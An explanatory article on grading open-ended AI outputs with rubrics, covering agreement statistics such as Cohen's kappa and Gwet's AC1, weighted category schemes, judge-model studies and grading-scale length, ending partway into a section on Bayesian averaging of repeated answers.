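# Scoring open-ended AI outputs with rubrics across domains, and handling disagreement between graders

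## What rubric scoring is and how agreement is measured

A rubric is a written grading scheme that lists what to look for in an answer and how much each item counts. Teachers have used rubrics for decades to grade essays, talks and science projects. People who test AI models now use them too, because many of the tasks they give to language models (the programs behind chatbots) have no answer key. A person or another model applies the rubric. Two graders often disagree even when they apply the same rubric to the same answer, and researchers use several statistics to measure the disagreement.

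### Three tasks without an answer key

Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models, have had an answer key. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching, which checks whether the model's answer is identical to a stored one, and 40.7% used no other method. Only 17.1% used a language model for any of the grading, and 13.0% used people.

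Exact matching is fine for "What is the capital of Peru?" It breaks down on requests like these:

- a small program to a loose brief: "Write something that tidies my folder of holiday photos"
- a short persuasive essay: 400 words to convince a town council to make its buses free
- a proposed experiment: a plan for finding out whether an afternoon nap helps people over 65 to remember names

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, short scripts that run a program on a known input and compare its output with an expected one. Someone has to choose the expected output in advance, but the photo brief doesn't specify one. A test that looks for one folder per year will fail a program that makes one folder per trip, even though the owner of the photos might well prefer that. Worse, a program can pass every test and still delete the blurred pictures without asking, if the person who wrote the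 tests didn't think to check for that.

The bus essay can't be checked by running it, and two good essays may share hardly a sentence. Looser text matching, which searches an answer for particular words or patterns, doesn't help much. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes such methods as cheap but brittle when the phrasing or formatting varies. For example, a search for "free buses" would miss an essay that urges the council to "abolish fares".

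The nap experiment's eventual result is no use for grading the plan, because a well-designed study may find that naps do nothing and a sloppy one may find a large effect by luck. The same problem arises in law, where a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *JudgmentBench*).

### The parts of a rubric

In ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, says a rubric has criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a strategy for turning judgments into a score. AI evaluators use the term more loosely. In many of their rubrics, there are no descriptions of quality levels, and the grader judges only whether the answer meets each requirement.

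A criterion is one requirement that the grader judges separately, such as "includes a comparison group that does not nap". Some rubrics instead have a fixed set of categories, such as invalid, wrong, partial and correct, and the grader assigns each answer to exactly one. The weight of a criterion or category is the number of points it is worth in the final score.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source system for rubric grading by language models, give a typical formula for combining weighted criteria. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight, which is negative for faults. Then

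$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Suppose the rubric for the photo program gives 3 points for running without errors, 2 for handling duplicates and 1 for clear folder names, and takes off 2 for deleting originals. A program that runs and names its folders well but ignores duplicates scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it also deletes originals it scores 2/6, or 0.33. Had the author of the rubric set that penalty at 4 points, the same program would score zero. The arithmetic is trivial. The weights are where the author's opinion enters, and two competent authors could easily choose different ones.

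A general rubric uses the same wording and categories across tasks and domains. "Supports its claims with evidence" would fit the bus essay and, more loosely, the nap experiment. A task-specific rubric has criteria written for one task, such as "estimates how much fare income the town would lose". Evaluators can also combine the two. *R2-Write* (2026), a study of open-ended writing by language models, scored each piece once against criteria for that request and once against general standards of quality.

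A grader is the person or model that applies the rubric, and a judge model is a language model used as a grader. Expert labels are grades from qualified people, which evaluators use to check other graders.

### One grade or several, one answer or two

A holistic grader considers everything together and gives one overall grade. An analytic grader grades each criterion separately, and a formula may then combine the grades. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) add an "atomic" level in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models. At this level, each criterion is a yes-or-no question. They treat holistic grading as a forerunner of the rubric rather than a full rubric method, which is a stricter definition than the one used in education.

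Separate grades show which requirement an answer failed, but whether they are also more accurate depends on the model and the task. They may limit the halo effect, in which a grader who likes the opening of the bus essay marks its arithmetic too leniently. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch's system queries the judge model separately for each criterion. Dev and colleagues tested that kind of splitting on four expert-graded benchmarks with five models, and it did consistently worse than simpler approaches. A plain single rubric worked best, cutting the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The wording of the instructions also matters. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), detailed guidelines brought models closer to human raters when the task was to give one overall grade, while short keyword prompts usually did better when the task was to give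 several separate grades. However, the overall and separate grades came from different collections of essays, which may explain part of this difference.

The grader may also compare two answers and say which is better, without scoring either. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people do this more reliably than they assign a value to one thing in isolation. Yang and colleagues tested the idea on practising lawyers. They had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality, then collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons from the same pool of lawyers. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time. Rank correlation is a coarse measure when there are only three levels per task. On a second measure, the share of individual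 judgments that put a pair in the right order, the gap was narrower, but the rubrics still did poorly, at 0.542 against 0.669 for the comparisons.

Comparison only ranks answers, so an evaluator learns that one nap experiment is better than another but not whether either is worth running. It also requires a second answer, which, as Dev and colleagues note, is not always available.

### From essay readers to judge models

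Research on disagreement between graders is older than the scoring rubric. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers, who gave the same work different grades. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) reports a much larger study at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. Fifty-three readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale, with no common standard. They gave 94% of the papers at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean that their grades rose and fell together exactly.

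More than half of the variation in grades was random or due to tastes unique to individual readers. The rest reflected a core of agreement about which papers were good, and differences between five "schools of thought" among the readers. *An assessment beach read* (Suskie, 2015) describes these schools as centred on ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording.

Mass testing had to manage this. In December 1963 about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay for the College Board, the body behind the main American college entrance tests, and 145 readers scored them in a week. According to ETS's *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964), each candidate's score was the sum of two readings. Diederich instead told readers what to look for. By 1974, Suskie writes, the five factors had become a "rating slip" with eight criteria, each scored on a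 five-point scale. Ideas and organisation counted double, so a perfect paper earned 50 points. In 1977 Richard Lloyd-Jones, a writing scholar at the University of Iowa, used the word "rubric" for a five-point scoring guide, and the term remained in use.

*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) was, by its own account, the first paper to propose replacing human raters with language models. A month later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared strong models' judgments of chatbot answers with those of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. The models' judgments agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

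Early judge models mostly gave one overall verdict. Chen and colleagues trace the later shift toward explicit criteria partly to a change in how developers train models. Training against automatic checks worked well in mathematics and coding, but in open-ended tasks no program could tell a good answer from a bad one. Rubrics partly filled what Chen and colleagues call the "verification gap" in these tasks.

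### Five measures of agreement

That 80% is percentage agreement, or raw agreement, which is the share of cases in which two graders give the same grade. The measure is simple but easily inflated, because two graders who say "yes" to nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither has read the answers.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each grader handed out grades at their usual rates but without regard to the answers, then

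$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of graders and missing grades, and it can treat a one-point gap on a scale as less serious than a four-point gap.

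The intraclass correlation measures agreement between graders on numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or noise.

Macro F1 measures how well a grader matches a set of grades treated as correct, usually expert labels. For each category, F1 combines precision (of the answers the grader put in the category, the share that belong there) with recall (of the answers that belong there, the share the grader found). Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

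### A kappa by hand

Suppose two graders each check ten photo programs against ten criteria, making 100 judgments per grader. Most of the programs meet most of the criteria.

| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: not met | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The graders agree on 90 + 2 = 92 judgments, so $p_o$ = 0.92. Each says "met" 94% of the time. By chance alone, they would both say "met" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of cases and both say "not met" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so $p_e$ = 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 ≈ 0.29. That is only "fair" agreement on a popular scale from the 1970s, although the scale's cut-offs were based only on opinion.

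Now suppose the programs are worse and the graders say "met" half of the time, with 46 shared "met", 46 shared "not met" and the same eight disagreements. Raw agreement is still 92%, but $p_e$ falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.84. If instead the two shared "not met" judgments in the table become shared "met", raw agreement stays at 92% and kappa drops to −0.04.

Statisticians know this as the kappa paradox, and it turns up constantly in rubric grading. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had graders rate machine-made extracts of legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one scale where the graders gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models apply 931 yes-or-no criteria to the reports of three AI research systems. Raw agreement was no higher, at 78.5%, but kappa was 0.53, because "met" and "not met" were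 closer to balance. (Working backwards through the formula, chance agreement there was about 54%, against 89% in the photo example.)

Some researchers conclude that kappa is the wrong tool. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities, observed agreement was 84.2% and kappa 0.042, with a 95% confidence interval that ran all the way from −1 to 1. They recommend always using Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one category comes to dominate. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of judge models, likewise leaves kappa out for its lopsided samples and gives raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two categories. The choice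 makes a large difference to the photo example:

| Measure | Most criteria met | Half of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Macro F1, with A as the reference | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The low kappa still reflects a real problem. In the first table, ten programs got a "not met" from at least one grader, but only two got it from both. These graders can reliably show whether the programs are good on the whole, but not which ones delete photos, and an AC1 of 0.91 would not reveal this. A low kappa also reflected a real problem in the data of Zec and colleagues. Their evaluators also classified the design of each trial, with a kappa of 0.230 and an AC1 of 0.781, and the paper attributes the lopsided classifications to evaluators who lacked the expertise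 to recognise the less common designs.

It is sensible to publish several measures, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does with alpha, kappa and raw agreement, and even better to publish the counts. A reader can calculate every coefficient above from the four counts in a two-by-two table, but can't reconstruct the table from kappa alone.

### Two questions that divide the field

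Rubrics range from criteria written for a single task to criteria meant to cover many tasks. Popham criticised both extremes in 1997. Task-specific criteria allowed fast scoring and close agreement between scorers, but taught pupils nothing they could apply to other tasks. The most general criteria were too vague to explain what made an answer good. The complaint about teaching matters less to someone who only wants to measure a model, and people who evaluate AI have moved towards both extremes. Some assign every answer, whatever its domain, to one of a few weighted categories, which lets them pool results and calculate a Bayesian posterior (a probability distribution) for a model's average score. Others pay experts to write new criteria for each question.

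The other dispute is over what disagreement between graders means. One grader gives the bus essay top marks because it is stirring, and another marks it down because its costings are thin. One of them may be wrong, in which case more graders or better training should help. The problem may instead be a vague criterion, such as "is persuasive", that leaves each grader to guess what counts. *Exposía* (2026), a study of graded research proposals and peer feedback by students, traced some of its lowest reliability figures to specific rubric failures of this kind, and others only to the rarity of the faults being graded. The two graders may also belong to different schools of thought, like Diederich's readers, in which case the essay deserves both grades.

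## The view that one set of weighted categories can serve every task

The most ambitious view of how general a rubric can be is that a few fixed categories are enough for every task. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this in *Don't Pass@k*. Their main aim is to rank models from a limited number of repeated answers, but they call the method "intentionally domain-agnostic". The evaluator supplies only a weight for each category and a rule that assigns every output to one. They suggest the categories bad, okay, good and excellent for summaries, and unsafe, borderline and safe for chatbot safety.

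Hariri and colleagues claim that the same method works everywhere, not that the same categories do. But one could easily extend their claim to categories. People already use words like "wrong" and "partly right" about programs, essays and experiments, and an evaluator who uses only such words can compare the results.

If $p_k$ is the share of a model's answers that belong in category $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that category, the model's score is

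$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

The paper's Bayesian formulas estimate this number, and the uncertainty around it, from a limited number of trials.

Weighted categories can express any checklist of yes-or-no criteria, however specialised. For example, a checklist of ten criteria is equivalent to a scheme with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ categories, one for each pattern of ticks, where each category's weight is the sum of the weights of the ticked criteria. The view that one set of categories can serve every task assumes that a handful of them will lose little that matters.

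Another attraction is that grading the answers is separate from choosing the category weights. Once graders have sorted the answers, a hospital that especially needs to avoid confident errors and a student who only wants the right answer can apply different weights to the same counts without regrading. Adding the same number to every weight, or multiplying every weight by the same positive number, never changes which model comes first. With three categories, the worst can therefore be set to 0 and the best to 1, leaving only the middle weight to choose.

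### How to design the categories

Hariri and colleagues tried the method on competition mathematics, where they built twelve schemes from the same recorded signals. The signals include whether the answer is correct, how long it is, what probability the model assigned to its own words, and whether the final result is in a box, which the prompt tells most of the models to add with a standard typesetting command. A small verifier model also estimates the chance that the answer is correct, wrong or off-task. Numerical cut-offs turn these signals into conditions such as "confident" and "verbose", and each category is a combination of conditions.

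Every answer should belong in exactly one category. In the Conf-Wrong Penalty, one of the twelve schemes, the categories for confident and unsure wrong answers can overlap because their definitions use different cut-offs. A wrong answer is confident if it is in the most confident 60% of wrong answers, and unsure if it is outside the most confident 40% of all answers. A wrong answer of middling confidence can meet both definitions, so its category depends on which one the software checks first. Another scheme, Verifier-Only, seems to have gaps. Its top category requires the verifier to give at least a 60% chance that the answer is correct. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a 45% chance of being wrong may fit nowhere.

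A simple way to avoid both problems is to ask yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, stop at the first answer that determines the category, and put whatever is left in a final category.

All twelve schemes reserve a category for invalid output, meaning text that got stuck repeating itself or that the verifier rates as at least 50% likely to be off-task. Keeping invalid answers separate from wrong ones is useful even if both receive no credit, because many wrong answers suggest that the model is bad at mathematics, while many invalid ones suggest that something is broken, such as the prompt.

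"Invalid" should describe the answer, not the grader's uncertainty about it. In Rao and Callison-Burch's system, a judge model that lacks the information to decide on a criterion can return "cannot assess", and the evaluator chooses how to score that result. For example, the photo program that ran well and named its folders clearly, but ignored duplicates, scored 4/6. Suppose instead that the test folder contained no duplicates, so the judge couldn't tell whether the program handles them. The score would still be 4/6 if the evaluator counted the criterion as unmet, but it would be 4/4 if the evaluator dropped the criterion, as Rao and Callison-Burch usually did in their own experiments.

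Graders also need to be able to decide the category from evidence that the evaluator has named. "Confident" might mean that an answer sounds sure of itself, but in Hariri and colleagues' schemes it means that the model assigned a high probability, on average, to the words it wrote. This definition is precise, but the cut-off for confident errors is a percentile, so about 60% of the wrong answers on any dataset will count as confident, even if every model becomes much more cautious.

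### Four of the twelve schemes

The schemes have between three and eight categories. These four show the range of what they reward:

| Category | Exact Match | Strict Compliance | Format Aware | Conf-Wrong Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| 1 | wrong | wrong, or correct but unboxed | wrong and unboxed | wrong and confident |
| 2 | correct | correct and boxed | wrong but boxed | wrong but unsure |
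| 3 | | | correct but unboxed | correct |
| 4 | | | correct and boxed | |

For Format Aware, Hariri and colleagues suggest weights of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. These give two points for a correct answer and one for using the box, so a wrong but boxed answer earns a third of full credit.

The choice of scheme can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose Model A solves every problem but never uses the box, while Model B always uses the box but solves only half of the problems. Under Exact Match, which awards one point only for a correct answer, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. Under Format Aware, each scores 67% of the maximum. Under Strict Compliance, which awards one point only for its top category, A scores 0% and B scores 50%.

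None of these verdicts is a mistake. A is useless to a program that reads only what is inside the box, but a student who wants help with homework would hardly notice that the box was missing.

The Conf-Wrong Penalty reflects a different concern, that an error does more damage when the model is confident in it. The penalty applies only loosely to grading by readers, who see an answer's wording but not the probabilities behind it. An evaluator with the same concern could still give 0 points for a confident error, 1 for an unsure one and 3 for a correct answer.

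The category numbers in these schemes are only labels, and using them as weights is risky. In a related scheme called Conf-Calibrated, unsure errors are category 1 and confident errors are category 2. An evaluator who used those numbers as points would reward confident errors, which the scheme is meant to punish.

### How the rankings moved

Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models 80 times on each of 120 problems from four mathematics contests. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 came first under every scoring scheme they compared, and the weakest models stayed near the bottom. Qwen's lead over the runner-up was largest under the Conf-Wrong Penalty and smallest under Verifier-Only.

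The order of models in the middle of the ranking depended on the scheme. When the scheme accounted for whether the verifier agreed that an answer was correct, OpenThinker2-32B ranked slightly above gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI) at medium reasoning effort. Under two schemes that account for confidence, gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort overtook OpenThinker2-32B.

Format Aware, Strict Compliance and a scheme called Length-Robust gave similar rankings. Hariri and colleagues conclude that formatting and length rarely change the top places once the score reflects correctness. This conclusion is reasonable for formatting, and the similar rankings suggest that few real models behave like Model A. But they are weak evidence about length, because Length-Robust has the same three categories as Exact Match and does not measure length.

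The scheme therefore matters most when models are close, which is also when people most want a ranking. Hariri and colleagues warn that people could cherry-pick a rubric to exaggerate a model's performance. The obvious safeguard is to fix the categories and weights before seeing any results.

### One scheme for a program, an essay and an experiment

It is easier to judge the general view with an actual scheme for the photo program, the bus essay and the nap experiment. This one has five categories, and the grader asks up to four questions in order:

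1. Is this an attempt at the task? If not, it is invalid.
2. Would using it as it stands do serious damage? If so, it is harmful.
3. Does it do the main job? If not, it is wrong.
4. Does it need repairs first? If so, it is partial, and if not, it is correct.

| Category | Weight | Photo program | Bus essay | Nap experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 0 | advice on buying a camera, with no code | an essay about trains | a history of sleep research, with no plan |
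| Harmful | −2 | deletes photos without asking | cites an invented accident figure | tells participants to stop taking their medicine |
| Wrong | 0 | crashes before moving anything | argues for cheaper fares, not free ones | has no comparison group |
| Partial | 1 | sorts the photos but skips those with no date | makes the case but never mentions the cost | has a comparison group but no test of memory for names |
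| Correct | 2 | sorts everything and loses nothing | makes the case and explains who will pay | is ready to run and would answer the question |

The order of the questions resolves most conflicts. A program that sorts the photos well but deletes the blurred ones is graded as harmful because the grader answers the question about damage first.

Suppose Model C writes ten photo programs: seven are correct, one is partial and two are harmful. Model D writes four correct programs, five partial ones and one wrong one. C scores (7 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.1, and D scores (4 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 1.3. If the penalty for harm were 1 point instead of 2, they would tie at 1.3. With no penalty, C would lead 1.5 to 1.3.

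Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect which model ranks higher. If Model E writes six correct programs and four partial ones, it beats D under any weights that keep the categories in the same order of merit, because E has more correct programs than D and also more that are at least partial. This is worth checking before debating whether a partial answer deserves one point or one and a half.

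When the weights do matter, they seem to carry over from one task to another less easily than the categories do. With a penalty of 2, a model that is correct half of the time and harmful the other half scores zero, the same as a model that never produces anything. That penalty is surely too lenient for a program working on someone's only copies of their photos, but it may be too harsh for the bus essay, where a fact-checker could remove the invented figure in a minute.

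Applying the scheme also requires understanding the task. All three columns use the question "Does it do the main job?", but someone had to decide that a nap study with no comparison group fails to do its job. The entries in the table look rather like short task-specific rubrics, and it is also unclear whether "partial" marks the same level of quality in an essay as in a program.

### One overall judgment or many small ones

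A grader could pick a category directly, or answer a series of smaller questions and let a formula pick it. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a judge model:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one grade.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required item separately, and a program adds up the results.
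- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into sub-criteria, and a program fits their weights to artificial examples.
- **DSPy optimisation:** a software tool adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

They used 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, and 596 responses to harmful requests. The error is the average gap between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, adjusted for the length of the scale. Averaged over the five judge models, the errors were as follows (in %):

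| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 45.4 |
| List of items | – | 14.6 | 9.2 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6 | – | – | 25.7 |
| DSPy optimisation | 25.8 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 20.5 |

The single rubric did better than the list of items on three of the four tasks. On the biology answers, the list did better on average, but almost entirely because of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% with the single rubric to 15.5% with the list. Across the other four models, both methods had an error of about 14%. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have difficulty handling many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones handle them well.

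In a small pilot, GPT-4.1 with the single rubric gave essay grades closer to the experts' than three administrative assistants did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. It also had a lower error than three research assistants on the biology answers, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for individual graders.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple scheme, but it isn't evidence that one scheme can serve every task. The rubric was "single" in that it used one prompt, but that prompt included a list of 1 to 22 items that experts had written for each biology question. The more elaborate methods also relied on criteria written by a model or on artificial examples, so versions carefully prepared by people might have done better.

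The headline reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points comes from comparing the main judge models with weaker ones that also used a single rubric, so it reflects the choice of judge more than the method. As of late 2026, all of these judges are several generations old, and none was a reasoning model.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether smaller edits to the rubrics given to judge models made the models agree more closely with grades people had already given under the original rubrics. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, graded school essays and responses to instruction-following tasks. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders put every pair of answers in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders.

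With GPT-4o, the best version for essays added more context and three graded examples (one good, one middling and one poor), and scored each criterion in a separate call to the model. It had the highest agreement with people on every criterion, though some of the gains were tiny. One of the larger gains was for word choice, where tau rose from 0.439 with all the criteria in one call to 0.554. Ignoring ties, the judge and the people agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs, up from about 72%.

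Separate calls mattered most for instruction following, where the rubric was a list of yes-or-no questions. When GPT-4o answered all the questions at once, it heavily favored "yes", and tau was 0.167. When it answered them one at a time, tau was 0.464.

The effects of other edits depended on the judge or the rubric. For one essay question, giving Llama the examples and context on top of separate calls made agreement significantly worse on three of the five criteria. The original overall rubrics came with 10 to 18 example essays, which Huynh and colleagues tried cutting to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell slightly for the two general rubrics and rose slightly for the task-specific one. Perhaps a general rubric needs more examples to show what its words mean for a particular task. But only the examples for the general rubrics came with explanations, so the explanations may have caused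 the difference instead.

Making many small judgments, even in separate calls, did not reliably beat giving one overall grade. In instruction following, GPT-4o's single five-point grade agreed with people's overall grades better (0.536) than its yes-or-no answers agreed with people's (0.464). Huynh and colleagues suggest that equal weights may be part of the reason, since some instructions matter more than others. On the essays, splitting the rubric mostly helped GPT-4o where the overall rubric was complicated, and mostly didn't where it was simpler.

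These results fit those of Dev and colleagues fairly well. An evaluator who needs only one grade can usually ask for just that, at least with a capable judge.

Huynh and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's overall grades matched its separate grades more closely than human overall grades matched human separate grades. Under the edited essay rubrics, tau was 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.59 to 0.68 for people. The comparison is not fair, because the same model gave both sets of grades while different people gave the two human sets. GPT-4o's higher agreement may also mean that one general impression of the essay drives all its grades, which would make its separate grades less informative than they look.

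### How many levels to use

A scheme with ordered categories works much like a short numerical scale, and judge models have trouble with short scales. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models grade two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one better than the other according to GPT-4. Each judge graded every answer ten times on a scale of 1 to 5 and ten times on a scale of 1 to 10.

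Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common grade only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so only 40–50% of the time. The grades also clustered near the top of the scale. Some judges gave even the worse answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, presumably because most answers look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

Bunching leads to ties. The published figures for two of the judges imply these results (in % of pairs):

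| Judge and scale | Better answer scored higher | Tie | Worse answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

The longer scale reduced ties for both Llama and InternLM, but it helped Llama more. Llama's right orderings rose by 11.1 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so the extra levels carried some information. InternLM's right orderings rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, so it broke ties no better than chance.

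Girrbach and colleagues instead calculate finer grades from the probabilities the judge gives each grade. If a judge puts a 60% probability on a grade of 4 and 40% on a grade of 5, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. The result doesn't change from run to run, and ties are rare. The method improved average accuracy at picking the better answer by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary grades on the ten-point scale, but it failed completely for one judge that couldn't follow the prompt. The same calculation works for named categories, with their weights in place of the grades, if the evaluator can see the judge's probabilities.

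The evidence mildly favours short grading scales. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six judge models graded the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students and the models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. All graders could use fractions on every scale, so the higher agreement on the 0–5 scale did not come from having fewer possible grades. But the best scale varied between benchmarks, and on open-ended tasks some models' grades changed with the scale by more than rescaling would explain.

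*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use their long-term memories, also uses a five-point scale, chosen after a trial of scales from five to ten points with three judge models. Exact agreement was only 40% even on the five-point scale. The trial had only 30 samples, and exact agreement tends to favour short scales because graders are more likely to match by chance when there are fewer grades. The benchmark uses three levels (failure, partial success and success) for the simpler question of whether the chatbot made good use of a memory.

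Rao and Callison-Burch's system has binary criteria (met or not met), ordinal criteria (ordered levels) and nominal criteria (categories with no order), but it leaves out continuous scores. For ordinal and nominal criteria, the evaluator gives each option a value between 0 and 1. The system shuffles the options by default, so that a judge's preference for a position in the list, such as the first, doesn't consistently favour the same grade.

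In a test of the three types of criteria on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one binary criterion, factual accuracy. On the four ordinal criteria, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. On the nominal criterion, response length, it matched 81% of the time but caught only 14% of the responses that were too wordy.

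The only binary criterion was factual accuracy, which may be easier to judge than helpfulness, so the results don't show that binary criteria are the most reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend choosing a format that suits the quality being judged rather than using one format for everything. The choice of judge mattered more than any of the settings they tried. With default settings, exact agreement was 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 51.0% for GPT-5.4-nano and 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Turning off shuffling made GPT-5.4-nano worse and Llama better.

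All this suggests building a general scheme from a few categories, describing each one in words, and testing the judge on them before trusting it. None of it shows that five is the right number of categories.

### The missing test

The main gap in the case for general categories is that Hariri and colleagues tested their twelve schemes only on competition mathematics, which has an answer key. Eleven of the schemes use correctness to define their categories, and the other, Verifier-Only, relies on a model built to check answers of this kind. Formatting, confidence and length add detail to a judgment of correctness that nobody disputes.

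There is no such fact for the bus essay. The graders have to decide whether it is "correct", and a scheme that starts from correctness doesn't help them do that. Hariri and colleagues suggest using the method for summaries and chatbot replies, but they didn't test it on them. Their results show that the arithmetic works when the labels are sound, and that rankings near the top can stay the same when the scheme changes, but not that people or judge models could apply the same categories reliably to essays and experiments.

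Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not resolve disagreement or bias in the rubric or the labels, and that designing good rubrics and calibrating judges are separate problems. More trials don't solve these problems either. If a judge calls every stirring essay correct, grading a thousand more essays will give a very precise estimate of how often the model writes stirring essays, not of how often it writes correct ones. If one grader calls the bus essay correct while another calls it partial, the formula works equally well with either label.

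## Bayesian averaging over repeated answers

A weighted score depends on how often a model's answers fall in each category, and one answer per question gives a poor estimate of that frequency. A model that writes a good photo program three times out of four will appear unable to write one if the evaluator samples only a bad attempt.

Scores averaged over many questions can still vary noticeably between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 attempts by six AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps). Success rates from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that a plain web-browsing agent could beat an agent with an added skill or memory module in one run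 and lose to it in another.

Judge models add some randomness to scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, the standard deviation of the success rate over three full runs was 1.2 points for one agent and 0.7 for another. When the judge regraded fixed sets of answers three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.8 points.

Hariri and colleagues therefore ask the model each question several times. They then combine the grades with the evaluator's prior assumptions to calculate a posterior for the model's score.

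### From counts to a posterior

Suppose there are $M$ questions, $N$ answers (trials) to each, and $K$ grade categories. The grades form a table with $M$ rows and $N$ columns. The order within a row doesn't matter, so the evaluator needs only the counts $n_{ik}$, the number of answers to question $i$ in category $k$.

The counts depend on unknown probabilities $p_{ik}$, where $p_{ik}$ is the chance that the model's next answer to question $i$ belongs in category $k$. The aim is to estimate the average of $\sum_k w_k\,p_{ik}$ over the questions.

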